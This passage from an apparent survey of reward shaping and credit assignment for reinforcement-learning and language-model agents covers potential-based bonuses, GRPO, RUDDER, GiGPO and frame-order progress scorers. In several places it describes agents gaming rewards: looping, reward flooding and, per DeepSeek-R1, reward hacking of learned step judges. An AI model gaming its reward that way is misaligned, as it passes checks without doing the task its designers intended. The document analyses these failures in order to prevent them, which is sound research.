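Shaping also made early training more dangerous. With the large view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. The rule that a final potential must be 0 helps to explain this. All the potentials here are negative, so an agent that dies moves from a negative potential to 0 and receives the difference as a reward. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava gives about 0.5, while the best step forward gives only 0.12. Dying is never the best policy, because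 the shaping rewards add up to the same total as in a successful episode and the agent misses the reward for the goal. But the agent has to learn that, and a real robot could do serious damage in the process.

On the easy task with the small view, both potentials did worse than no shaping. The difference was statistically clear only for the straight-line potential (p = 0.002), because the shortest-path results varied so much, with seven of ten runs succeeding and three never learning. The failed agents went in loops until time ran out, which gave them more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal would have.

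Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that runs failed because a negative potential gives the agent a small positive reward for standing still, like the 0.1 for pressing the lamp button in the corridor. They raised the potential by 1, which turns that reward into a penalty. Two of ten new runs still failed, so the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the agent's limited view may have made its returns too hard to predict, but they didn't test this.

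These are two small tasks with one learning algorithm, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact effect sizes. The shortest-path potential also used the full map and the goal's position. When the objective is hidden, a designer would have to guess, and the guess could easily be more like the straight-line potential.

### The case for giving up the guarantee

Some researchers decide that the guarantee isn't worth its restrictions. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to carry out tasks on websites, giving it extra reward for reaching milestones. A larger model judged whether it had reached them. This training raised Gemma3-12B's success rate on the WebArena-Lite benchmark from 6.4% to 43.0%. The best earlier open system, WebRL, had reached 38.4%.

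The paper argues that exact potential-based shaping is rarely practical in such environments because nobody knows the true potentials. That alone isn't a good reason, since the guarantee holds even when the potentials are wrong. A better reason is that a guarantee about the best possible policy matters little for a model that still fails more than half of its tasks. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the milestones, because the rise from 6.4% includes everything the model gained from training, and the comparison with WebRL is between two complete systems. Elsewhere, the paper claims that its milestone rewards guarantee no bias against the main goal, which is inconsistent with its decision to relax the guarantee.

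Lidayan and colleagues found some direct evidence that a potential can be too weak a guide. They trained an agent on Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. Rewarding the agent directly for its distance from the bottom led it to avoid the goal and keep collecting that reward. Using the same distance as a potential kept the best policy intact but didn't help the agent learn. They suggest that this was because the car lost potential each time it rolled back to build up speed. The agent learned to reach the goal sooner when the potential was the greatest distance reached so far in training, slightly smoothed, which never falls when the car rolls back.

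In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions as Python code. In one of their tasks, DoorKey-8×8, which resembles the key corridor, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without shaping, and in 97.6% with rewards that the language model revised after short test runs. These rewards weren't potential-based and weren't guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

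The language model's first attempts failed mainly because they misread what the environment's data or functions meant, or because they caused *reward flooding*, in which the agent accumulates shaping rewards without finishing the task. The researchers' software warns of possible flooding when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. The language model then receives the warning with its old code and writes a new version. A designer can use this test without knowing the objective, as long as the outcome is visible.

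Shaping was less useful where the agent could already learn without it. On the smaller DoorKey-5×5, agents without shaping succeeded in 99.8% of episodes, but the language model's first reward function reduced this to 85.3%. On LavaGap, success fell from 64.4% to 38.2%, and revising the reward function raised it only to 54.4%, though results on LavaGap varied widely between runs.

Success also depended heavily on which reward function the language model happened to write. On DoorKey-8×8, the success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across reward functions, but only 0.3 across repeated training runs with the same function. Much of the benefit of revision came from telling the language model about common failures. When Wang, Tang and colleagues gave the model this advice from the start, none of six comparisons across three language models showed a reliable gain from revision.

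The DoorKey-8×8 result shows that milestone rewards can be far better than no shaping, but not that they are better than a potential built from the same milestones.

### Choosing a bonus

A designer who can't state the objective but can see the outcome might proceed as follows.

1. Train a few agents with no bonus. If they win often enough to learn, leave the rewards alone. In the corridor, random play wins after about 12 episodes, so there is little to gain from a bonus and something to lose.

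2. If the agents hardly ever win, and there is a plausible guess about which states are more promising, use the guess as a potential. Apply the same γ as the learner, set the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, and keep it well below the value of the outcome. Then check the program by adding up the discounted shaping rewards of some finished episodes. Each total should equal −Φ(s₀). Run the agent several times with and without the potential, since even a sensible one can stop some runs from learning.

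3. If the potential doesn't help, and the guess is about a specific event such as picking up a key, pay for that event once per episode. Limit the damage by limiting the size of the bonus. If all the bonuses in an episode are positive and add up to at most B, the policy that is best with them has a true return at most B below the maximum. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for success, a total of 0.05 can therefore cost at most five percentage points of success. This limit doesn't apply to an agent that hasn't finished learning, so watch for rising bonuses without rising success.

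4. If there is no useful guess, use a novelty bonus that decays, and keep the counts from one episode to the next. With the corridor's counter masked, γ = 1 and a bonus of 1/√N for a frame's Nth appearance, 20 steps earn less than 1 point once the agent has seen every frame more than 400 times. After that, no losing episode can pay more than a win. In a large game the agent will keep finding new frames, so the designer has to lower the whole bonus on a schedule.

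The designer should reduce milestone and novelty bonuses to zero before training ends. If the agent then stops winning, it was probably working for the bonuses. If it keeps winning, the designer can safely leave them off.

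## Using an outcome known only at the end to judge earlier steps

Once an agent has won a few episodes, a designer can compare them with the failures and give intermediate rewards for the steps that seem to have caused the wins. Researchers call this *credit assignment*, which means deciding how much each earlier step contributed to a later outcome.

These methods start with a set of finished episodes, each labeled R = 1 for success or R = 0 for failure. They differ in how they divide credit or blame for that outcome among the steps.

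### The same credit for every step

The simplest method gives every step the verdict of its episode. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a widely used version for language models. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and every step of attempt i receives

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If three attempts out of ten succeed, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Every step of a win gets a credit of +1.53 and every step of a failure gets −0.65. In the corridor, a lamp press during a winning episode gets the same credit as taking the key. The method relies on averaging over many episodes to correct this. If lamp presses are equally common in wins and failures, their credits cancel out.

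A related method gives each combination of state and action the average verdict of the recorded episodes that contain it:

r̂(s, a) = average of R over the episodes containing (s, a).

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, call this uniform redistribution because it treats every step of an episode as contributing equally.

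These methods need only the verdicts, as long as some are wins and some are failures, but the credit they assign is noisy. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, using ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home that the agent controls through text. At the peak, more than 40% of the actions that a model repeated in identical states got positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another. Such conflicts aren't always mistakes, since an action that leads to success half the time should precede both verdicts. But the credits largely cancel, so the model needs many attempts to learn anything from them. Between 39% and 47% of the attempts completed part of the task before failing, and GRPO treated them like attempts that achieved nothing.

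### The chance of success from here

A designer can reduce the noise by estimating how likely the agent is to succeed from each state and crediting a step with the change:

V(s) = probability that R = 1, given that the agent is in s

c_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), with V equal to the verdict at the end.

Suppose a mediocre corridor agent goes on to win 20% of the time when it doesn't have the key and 80% of the time when it does. The true chances would also depend on the agent's cell and the steps left, but two numbers are enough to show the method.

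| Event | Chance before | Chance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the key | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| reaches the exit with the key | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| runs out of time without the key | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| runs out of time with the key | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| presses the lamp button | 0.2 or 0.8 | the same | 0 |

A winning episode earns a total of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, the verdict minus the chance of winning at the start. This reward is the outcome reward plus potential-based shaping with V as the potential and γ = 1, so it leaves the best policy unchanged.

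The estimates depend on the agent as well as the corridor. A perfect player is certain to win from the start, so its success probability V is 1 both before and after it takes the key, and taking the key earns no credit. It can waste 13 of its 20 steps without losing any credit, but it loses the full point if it wastes one more. A success probability therefore doesn't measure distance to the goal, and the designer has to keep re-estimating it as the agent improves.

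In a small world, the designer can estimate V(s) as the share of wins among the episodes that passed through s. This requires each state to occur in several episodes. When states rarely repeat, a neural network has to generalize from similar states, and any error in its estimates becomes an error in the rewards.

### Splitting the verdict into contributions

Estimates for single states fail when the screen hides something important, such as whether the corridor agent has the key. *Return decomposition* avoids this by using the whole sequence of events. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network with a memory, called an LSTM, to predict the final outcome after every step. If g_t is the prediction after step t, that step receives

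r_t = g_t − g_{t−1}.

With g₀ = 0 and the success chances above, the first step in a win receives 0.2, taking the key receives 0.6 and reaching the exit receives 0.2, for a total equal to the verdict of 1. The network can produce these numbers even when the screen hides the key, because its memory can store the fact that the agent visited cell 0. If its last prediction differs from the verdict, the program adds the difference at the end, so the total always equals the verdict. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies therefore stay the same, even when the predictions are poor.

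They also prove what the best possible division looks like. Each step should receive, on average, the difference between successive Q-values, the expected returns of the actions taken:

q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

The expected sum of all later rewards is then zero, so an agent can compare actions by their average immediate reward without waiting to see what they lead to.

The network could learn to predict the outcome from the final frame alone, which in the ordinary corridor shows the agent at the exit and no key. The last step would then get all the credit. To discourage this, the method feeds the network mainly the differences between successive frames, where the key's disappearance shows up only when it happens.

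In one test, an agent had 20 moves on a 15 by 15 grid, and only the first two mattered. Going up and then right lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while any other opening earned 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right opening significantly faster than three kinds of potential-based shaping. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard learning algorithm gave higher final scores in 29 games and lower ones in 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. The RUDDER paper reports larger gains in four games chosen for their delayed rewards, but warns that the method handles very long sequences badly and can introduce spurious rewards.

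Ren and colleagues work with a more direct form of return decomposition, which they credit to Yonathan Efroni and colleagues. It looks for step rewards r̂ whose sum matches the verdict, by minimizing

L = average of (R − Σ_t r̂(s_t, a_t))².

Calculating this for an episode of 1,000 steps means processing every step. Their *randomized return decomposition* picks K of the T steps at random and scales up their sum:

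L_rand = average of (R − (T/K) Σ_{t in sample} r̂(s_t, a_t))².

They prove that the average cost of this shortcut is

L_rand = L + average of T² × Var(r̂) × (1/K) × (1 − (K−1)/(T−1)),

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the step rewards within an episode. The extra term is a penalty for uneven credit. With K = T it vanishes, and with K = 1 the method becomes uniform redistribution.

The penalty is useful. In the corridor, one solution that makes L zero gives 1 point for stepping onto the exit with the key and 0 for everything else. This is the same as the original reward, so the agent gains nothing. For a seven-step win with K = 1, this solution incurs a penalty of 6, while giving every step 1/7 incurs none. Intermediate values of K favour a compromise between the two.

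Ren and colleagues tested K = 64 on simulated walking robots, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Their method generally learned faster and ended with better policies than RUDDER or uniform redistribution. It also did better in most environments than a version without the penalty. But their single verdict was the sum of the benchmark's usual step rewards. In the corridor, success requires both the key and the exit, and fixed credits for the two events can't reproduce that, because either one alone must earn 0 and both together must earn 1.

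### Playing on from the middle

If the environment can return to an earlier state s, the designer can estimate V(s) by having the agent play M new episodes from s and taking the share it wins, instead of inferring V from old records. Comparing the estimates for the states just before and after a lamp press shows roughly how much the press changed the chance of winning.

Running 20 replays after every step of a 20-step corridor episode takes up to 3,800 extra button presses to judge the original 20. Twenty replays can easily distinguish a chance of 0.2 from one of 0.8, but distinguishing 0.50 from 0.55 with reasonable confidence takes about 800 replays from each state.

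*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* argues that such estimates are infeasible at scale for language-model agents, because their tasks are long and involve random feedback and irreversible actions. On the official ARC-AGI-3 test, the extra actions would also count against the agent.

### How a lamp earns credit by coincidence

Records alone can be misleading, especially when wins are rare. Suppose the corridor agent plays ten episodes and wins three. In each win, it happens to press the lamp button once after taking the key.

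| Episodes | Takes the key | Presses the lamp button | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | win |
| 1 | yes | no | failure |
| 1 | no | yes | failure |
| 5 | no | no | failure |

The agent wins 3 out of 4 episodes in which it takes the key and 3 out of 4 in which it presses the lamp button, so uniform redistribution gives both steps 0.75. A least-squares fit, which predicts the verdict from a constant plus one credit for each event, gives both 0.47. Crediting each step with the change in the estimated chance of success separates them a little. The agent wins 30% of episodes from the start, 75% after taking the key and 100% once it has also lit the lamp. Taking the key therefore gets 0.45, pressing the lamp button gets 0.25, and walking to the exit gets nothing.

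This accident isn't especially unlikely. If the agent presses the button in 40% of episodes regardless of what else happens, all three wins will include a press 6.4% of the time. Real screens contain many irrelevant details. With 20 independent details, each appearing in 40% of episodes, there is a 73% chance that at least one appears in all three wins.

To correct the mistake, the agent needs episodes in which it takes the key or presses the lamp button, but not both. Suppose it plays four more episodes. It wins the first two, in which it takes the key without touching the lamp, and fails the next two, in which it presses the lamp button without taking the key.

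| Method | Key, after 10 episodes | Lamp, after 10 | Key, after 14 | Lamp, after 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average verdict | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| change in success chance | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| least-squares fit | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

Least squares corrects the error fastest because it fits the two events together. The lamp keeps some credit under every method, mainly because of the early episode in which the agent took the key, left the lamp off and ran out of time. In a deterministic world, the agent can test whether the lamp press is necessary in one episode by repeating a winning sequence without it. If the agent still wins, the press wasn't necessary.

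More recordings of the same behaviour don't always help. If the agent always takes the key and presses the lamp button in the same episodes, a program can divide the credit between the two events in any way and fit the data equally well. Ren and colleagues call the general problem ill-posed because there are far fewer verdicts than steps; in this example, there are ten verdicts for as many as 200 steps. Separating the two events requires a deliberate change in behaviour, such as tossing a coin in each episode to decide whether to press the button.

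### Blind Squirrel

Will Dick's program Blind Squirrel used outcomes to guide play in the 2025 ARC-AGI-3 preview contest. It came second with a score of 6.71%, completing 13 levels in 109,108 actions. As ARC Prize describes it, the program built a graph of the frames it had seen and dropped actions that changed nothing or led back in a loop. Whenever the score rose, it labelled each state in that level with its distance to the milestone just reached. It then retrained a small image-recognition network on these labels to rank actions by how well they led toward the next milestone.

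Distance labels can work after a single success, since the program doesn't need to estimate a probability. They can also mistake an irrelevant action for progress. If the only known route to the exit includes turning on a lamp, the state after the lamp is turned on is one step closer to the exit than the state before, so turning it on looks like progress. Once the graph also contains the same route with the lamp off, both states are the same distance from the exit, and turning on the lamp no longer looks like progress.

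The labels arrive only after the agent has completed a level, so they help with the next level only if that level looks similar enough for the network to generalize. The contest results don't show how much the network contributed. A simpler entry, which ARC Prize classifies as rule-guided random play, completed 11 levels in 39,881 actions, although it scored only 2.24%.

*T2SPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It uses past successful attempts to predict how far each step is from success, then adds credit based on that prediction to the reward for the final outcome. It reports higher success rates than GRPO on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent must find and buy a product matching a description.

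### Step credit for language-model agents

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, found a way to compare actions without playing extra episodes. Their method, GiGPO, runs eight attempts at a task and looks for states that occur more than once. Two different actions from the same state form a natural experiment. Each action receives

A = A_episode + ω × A_step,

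where A_episode is the credit that GRPO would give and ω is a weight, which they set to 1. A_step compares the discounted return that followed the action with the average for all visits to that state.

A single winning episode can be enough to compare two actions. Suppose the corridor agent steps right, steps back to cell 2, and then follows the seven-step solution, winning on step 9. If we mask the step counter, the agent has been in the same state twice, stepping right the first time and left the second. With γ = 0.9, stepping right was worth 0.9⁸, or 0.43, and stepping left was worth 0.9⁶, or 0.53. Stepping left is therefore about 0.05 above their average and stepping right about 0.05 below it, although both steps were part of the same win.

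The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives success rates for the GiGPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 75.2% |

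*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) independently reran both methods on ALFWorld with the smaller model and found a slightly smaller gain, from 75.8% for GRPO to 85.5% for GiGPO.

GiGPO needs states to repeat. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of its groups contained at least two visits. With the corridor's step counter visible, a state could match only states at the same step of other episodes. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that noise or subtle differences can hide matching states. When no states match, the method reduces to GRPO.

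Comparing actions taken from matching states can still give misleading credit, because the return also depends on what the agent does afterwards. For example, an agent may correctly take a key and then waste the rest of the episode. In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) weight step credit by how much of the variation in returns seems to come from the chosen action. If later luck explains most of the variation, the step credit shrinks and the agent is judged mainly on the outcome of the whole attempt. They report consistent improvements on three benchmarks.

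Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025) come closer to return decomposition in *SPA-RL*. They first trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate expert attempts, then had it try each training task ten times. They used the outcomes of these attempts to train a second model to score every step, so that the scores in an attempt add up to its outcome. During reinforcement learning, each step earned its score, plus 0.5 if the environment could carry out the action.

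On ALFWorld tasks the agent hadn't seen, this raised success to 79.1%. PPO, a standard algorithm that used only the final outcome, reached 73.9%, and the best competing methods reached 75.4%. Without the progress scores, the agent still reached 77.6%, a difference of two tasks in the 134-task test set. Dividing the outcome equally among the steps, or giving random rewards, did no better than PPO. Estimates from extra rollouts came closest to the learned scores.

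The bonus for valid actions could encourage long episodes, just as rewarding changed frames does in the corridor. An agent that takes 20 valid but useless actions earns 10 points, while the progress scores of a successful attempt add up to about 1. The success rates suggest that this did little harm in these experiments, but the bonus isn't safe in general.

### The dispute over step-level rewards

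Some researchers think the final outcome is enough. The most influential example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on training a model to reason. An early version, R1-Zero, learned from rewards for correct final answers and for following a format, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

DeepSeek had also tried *process reward models*, which score individual steps of reasoning, and gave three reasons for not using them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is also hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And using a learned judge encourages *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to produce steps that score well without being right, so the judge needs resource-intensive retraining. DeepSeek found such models useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation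 in large-scale training.

Feng and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this view, since most of the improvement came from training on outcomes alone. That training raised the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld from 4.1% to 72.8%, and adding credit for individual steps raised it by another 13 percentage points.

The case for step credit is strongest for long tasks with many interactions. Feng and colleagues point out that group-based methods such as GRPO had mostly succeeded on tasks with a single response, such as mathematics problems. On ALFWorld's longest tasks, Wang, Yan and colleagues report success rates of 53.5% for GRPO, 79.5% for GiGPO and 92.9% for their own method, BEACON. The first two figures match Feng and colleagues' results for tasks involving two objects, so they were probably taken from that paper rather than measured again. BEACON also receives a signal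 from the environment when the agent reaches a milestone, such as picking up an object. The other two methods don't get this signal, and an agent with a hidden objective wouldn't have it either.

Step rewards are also more convincing when something reliable checks the steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to mark each step of a model's proof. Once one step fails, all later steps count as failures too. The paper reports that, in most settings, this works better than rewarding only complete proofs. But Lean can confirm that a step is valid even if it does nothing to finish the proof, just as pressing the lamp button is a legal move that brings the corridor agent no closer to the exit.

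DeepSeek's objections apply mainly to learned judges of correctness. GiGPO has no such judge for the agent to exploit, and it treats each action as a step, so nobody has to define what counts as one. SPA-RL's progress model is easier to exploit, because the agent may find actions that the model scores too highly. An agent designer could reasonably start with outcomes alone, add comparisons between repeated states if learning is slow, and train a progress model only if those comparisons are too rare.

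### What one verdict per episode can teach

How much an agent can learn from a verdict depends on how the steps determine the verdict. Suppose, for example, that a panel has three buttons and a secret sequence of 20 presses. If the verdict is the number of correct presses, the agent can find the sequence in 21 episodes. It plays any sequence first, then changes one press in each later episode. If the total rises, the new button is right. If it falls, the old one was right, and if it stays the same, the third button is right. But if the verdict is 1 for the complete sequence and 0 for everything else, there are about 3.5 billion sequences to try, and a near miss gets the same 0 as any other failure.

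Theoretical results therefore begin with assumptions about the verdict. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2021), Yonathan Efroni, Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor assume that the verdict is the sum of unseen step rewards. They estimate those rewards by least squares and prove limits on how much return the agent loses while learning. Niladri Chatterji and colleagues' *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) allows only verdicts of 0 or 1 and assumes that the chance of a 1 follows a model whose form is known but whose parameters are not, such as a logistic curve applied to a weighted sum of the episode's features. Under these assumptions, the agent's average loss per episode shrinks toward zero.

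Under the logistic model, an episode with more of the right features is more likely to get a favourable verdict, so partial success can be detected over many episodes. In the corridor, however, an agent that takes the key and stops in cell 4 always gets 0. The model could fit the corridor if one of its features were "reaches the exit with the key", but the designer would then have already included the goal among the features.

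In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a factor polynomial in the length of the episode. That factor can still matter in practice. If it were the square of the length, for example, it would be 400 for a 20-step episode. The result also assumes good *coverage*, meaning that the recorded data include the situations that a good policy would reach. In the corridor example, the data would need to include enough episodes in which the agent carries the key to the exit.

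An agent that collects its own data has to create this coverage. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Fan Chen and the same three researchers, gives an algorithm for which the data required grows with the cube of the episode's length and with a measure of how hard the environment is to cover. This result assumes that the learner's models can represent the relevant rewards and values. The paper also proves that in some environments, learning from outcomes takes exponentially more data than learning from step rewards, so the theory does not favor either side of the dispute in general.

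### Before the first success

None of these methods can learn what success requires from a record that contains only failures. GRPO subtracts an average of 0 from verdicts of 0, which leaves a credit of 0. The estimated chance of success stays at 0 in every state, and return decomposition can match every verdict by assigning 0 to every step. Blind Squirrel has no milestone from which to measure distances. *My FAULT* (2026) notes that GiGPO's credit also vanishes when every attempt in a group fails.

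Using the final outcome to judge earlier steps remains a problem while wins are rare. Random play wins about 8.5% of corridor episodes, so roughly half of all groups of eight episodes contain no win and give GRPO no learning signal. At ARC-AGI-3's threshold of one win in 10,000 attempts, about one group in 1,250 contains a win. Until wins become more common, the agent has to rely on novelty, information or a guess about the goal.

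The agent can still learn skills from its failures. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced *hindsight relabelling* in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). The policy receives a goal as part of its input. If the agent fails to reach that goal, the program also stores the episode with a goal the agent did reach and counts that copy as a success. For example, a corridor episode that ends in cell 4 with the key is a failure for the hidden objective but a success for "be in cell 4 with the key".

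With enough practice, the agent could learn to produce any of the corridor's 21 pictures other than the starting one. It still wouldn't know which one wins, but it could test them one by one, beginning with the most plausible. Finding the objective would then take at most 21 deliberate attempts, and fewer if the agent noticed other pictures along the way. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent would need a short list of likely goals.

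Relabelling can also make luck look like skill. In the corridor with the coin-toss lamp, pressing the button once lights the lamp 50% of the time. But a program that assigns the goal "light the lamp" only to episodes in which the lamp lights up will record a 100% success rate for that action.

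## Learning a progress estimate from recorded episodes

An agent that has never succeeded can still learn from recordings of another agent's or a person's successful attempts. Later frames in these recordings are usually closer to success than earlier ones, so a model that learns to put the frames in order can then estimate progress in the agent's own attempts.

Learning from recorded episodes helps when nobody can write the goal down. A skilled player may be unable to explain what ends a level but can still finish it, and the last frame of the recording shows a state that counts as success. One recorded win would also show which of the two lookalike corridors the agent is in, because the recording ends either at the exit with the key or in cell 4 with the lamp lit.

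### Elapsed time as a label

The simplest method labels each frame with the share of the attempt that has passed. If the attempt starts at time t₀ and succeeds at time t_S, the label is

y_t = (t − t₀) / (t_S − t₀).

For the seven-step solution, the labels 0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1 equal 1 − d/7. A model trained on these labels estimates how far along an attempt is, while the success probability from the previous section estimates how likely the attempt is to succeed.

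The labels are right only if the player advances steadily. Suppose the player walks to the exit, finds that nothing happens, goes back for the key and wins on step 13. The frame at the exit without the key gets the label 3/13, higher than the starting frame's 0, although the player now needs 10 more steps to win, up from 7 at the start.

The frames also have to show progress, and the model has to base its estimate on the parts that show it. The corridor's step counter alone is enough to put the frames in order. A model could use the counter to order every recording perfectly, and then estimate steady progress for an agent that presses the lamp button 20 times.

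### From shuffled frames to a reward

In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents with a reward based only on the order of frames. They first trained a scorer, a vision-language model that predicts the order of shuffled frames in a short clip from an expert's video. The first frame stays in place to show where the clip starts. Without the shuffling, the model could simply answer "1, 2, 3". They also cropped the Game Boy frames to remove cues such as completion time and remaining lives.

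The model describes each shuffled frame and gives it a rank, with higher ranks for later frames. The program compares these ranks with the true order using Spearman's rank correlation. For n frames without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σδᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where δᵢ is the difference between the predicted and true positions of frame i. A perfect order gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1. With four frames, swapping the last two gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The scorer learns by GRPO with ρ as its reward, and receives −1 if the program can't read its answer. On almost all videos, ρ rose above 0.9 within 300 training steps.

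The researchers then froze the scorer and used it to train an agent. Every 15 steps, the program takes the latest 15 frames, keeps the oldest in place, shuffles the others and has the scorer predict their order. It does this with two different shuffles, and the average of the two values of ρ is the agent's only reward. An agent whose frames look like a successful attempt played forwards gets close to 1, and one that undoes its progress should get a negative number. Because only the order affects the reward, the scorer doesn't have to estimate whether a frame is 30% or 60% of the way to success.

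The researchers tested this on three levels of Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle, and on the opening of a Kirby game. The table gives average success rates over five runs. Rank2Reward is an earlier method that also learns from the order of video frames.

| Reward | Catrap level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frame order (Maksyuta and colleagues) | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | – |
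| 1 for finishing the level | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |

On Catrap, the learned reward did better than the true outcome, probably because agents rarely reached the outcome by chance. The averages for levels 4 and 6 are uncertain, with standard deviations of 35 and 27 percentage points. On Kirby, the outcome alone worked much better.

The agents' prompts also described the goal. The description may not have mattered much, since a simple neural network used in place of the language model succeeded in 79%, 27% and 100% of attempts on the three Catrap levels.

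It is less clear how much the scorer's output depended on the goal. A scorer trained on a full playthrough of Catrap led to success rates of 100%, 47%, 60% and 7% on the four tests. One trained on videos of a robot arm opening doors and pressing buttons led to 100%, 87%, 53% and 13%. These are averages of only three runs, but the robot videos contain no information about how to win at Catrap, so the scorer may mostly reward general signs of progress, such as not returning to earlier positions. If so, it has the same limitation as a novelty bonus.

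The reward also has a flaw that success rates wouldn't reveal, which is that a slower solution can earn more. This can happen because the reward isn't the difference of a potential and is given again every 15 steps. If the corridor had a perfect scorer that ignored the lamp and the counter, and a final reward were given when the episode ended, the seven-step solution would earn 1. An agent that spread the same seven moves over 20 steps, pressing the lamp button in between, would also win, but it would earn about 0.96 on step 15 and again on step 20, nearly twice as much in total.

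### A dead end that scored well

In examples from Maksyuta and colleagues, a well-trained scorer gave 0.77 to a character moving toward the end of a level and −0.04 to one moving back and forth. But a scorer trained on a different level gave 0.66 to a character that walked left into a dead end on Catrap's level 3. Another scorer, not trained on Kirby, gave only 0.15 to clear progress in that game, which has a moving background.

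The scorer trained on level 1 had a correlation of 0.90 with the true order there, but −0.12 on level 3. A walk into a dead end resembles the beginning of a solution because both move steadily through new positions. Telling them apart requires information about whether the route leads on, which recordings of successes on another level don't contain.

The length of the window matters too. The researchers joined forward and reversed pieces of expert recordings into loops that made no net progress. With windows of one second, the total reward kept rising. With windows of about three to five seconds, it levelled off or fell, and with longer ones the rewards were close to zero. An agent rewarded over very short windows could therefore accumulate reward by repeating small movements that each look like progress.

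### Why a single frame isn't enough

When the corridor's screen doesn't show the key, an agent in cell 3 may be either two or eight steps from winning. An estimator that sees only the current frame must give the same answer v in both cases. Since

|v − 2| + |v − 8| ≥ 6,

its average error over the two cases is at least 3 steps, however well someone trains it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, prove the general version. If two equally common situations look the same but differ in progress by δ, any estimate from the current frame has an average error of at least δ/2.

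A single frame from a robot task may not be enough to estimate progress. It may no longer show something that matters, such as which mat a block came from. It may show the current step but not whether the robot has completed the earlier ones. The task may also repeat an event, so that the third press of a button looks like the seventh.

Giving the model the earlier frames can solve this in principle, but many models read only a sample of them. If the decisive event is visible in 5 of 100 frames, a random sample of 8 will miss it about two-thirds of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that even models that read the full history lost track of progress. In one recording, a robot pressed a button eight times and the model gave nearly the same value throughout.

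The researchers tested five progress models on 120 recordings of 24 tasks. They chose these tasks because progress in them depends on earlier events. Each model first received only the instruction for the whole task. Then the researchers split each recording into stages by hand and gave the model a written instruction for each stage. In one version, they started each stage's estimate at its true value. In the other, they started it at the model's final estimate for the previous stage. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 100.

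| Model | Whole-task instruction only | Told the stage and its true starting value | Told the stage, starting from its own last estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM | 18.0 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Robometer | 25.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| TOPReward | 31.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| VLAC | 24.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |

The middle column shows reductions of 77% to 82%, but most of this improvement comes from the information the researchers supplied. The recordings have 4.6 stages on average, so each stage covers about 22 points. If progress rises evenly, a program that always outputs the midpoint of the correct stage has an average error of about 5 points without using any frames. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models can estimate progress but lack the right context is therefore too generous. The last column is a fairer test, with reductions of 7% to 70%.

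Another simple rule, always answering 50, gives an average error of 25 if progress is spread evenly between 0 and 100. That is about the same as the errors for VLAC and Robometer in the first column, and lower than TOPReward's. The models did get some of the order right, with rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.74.

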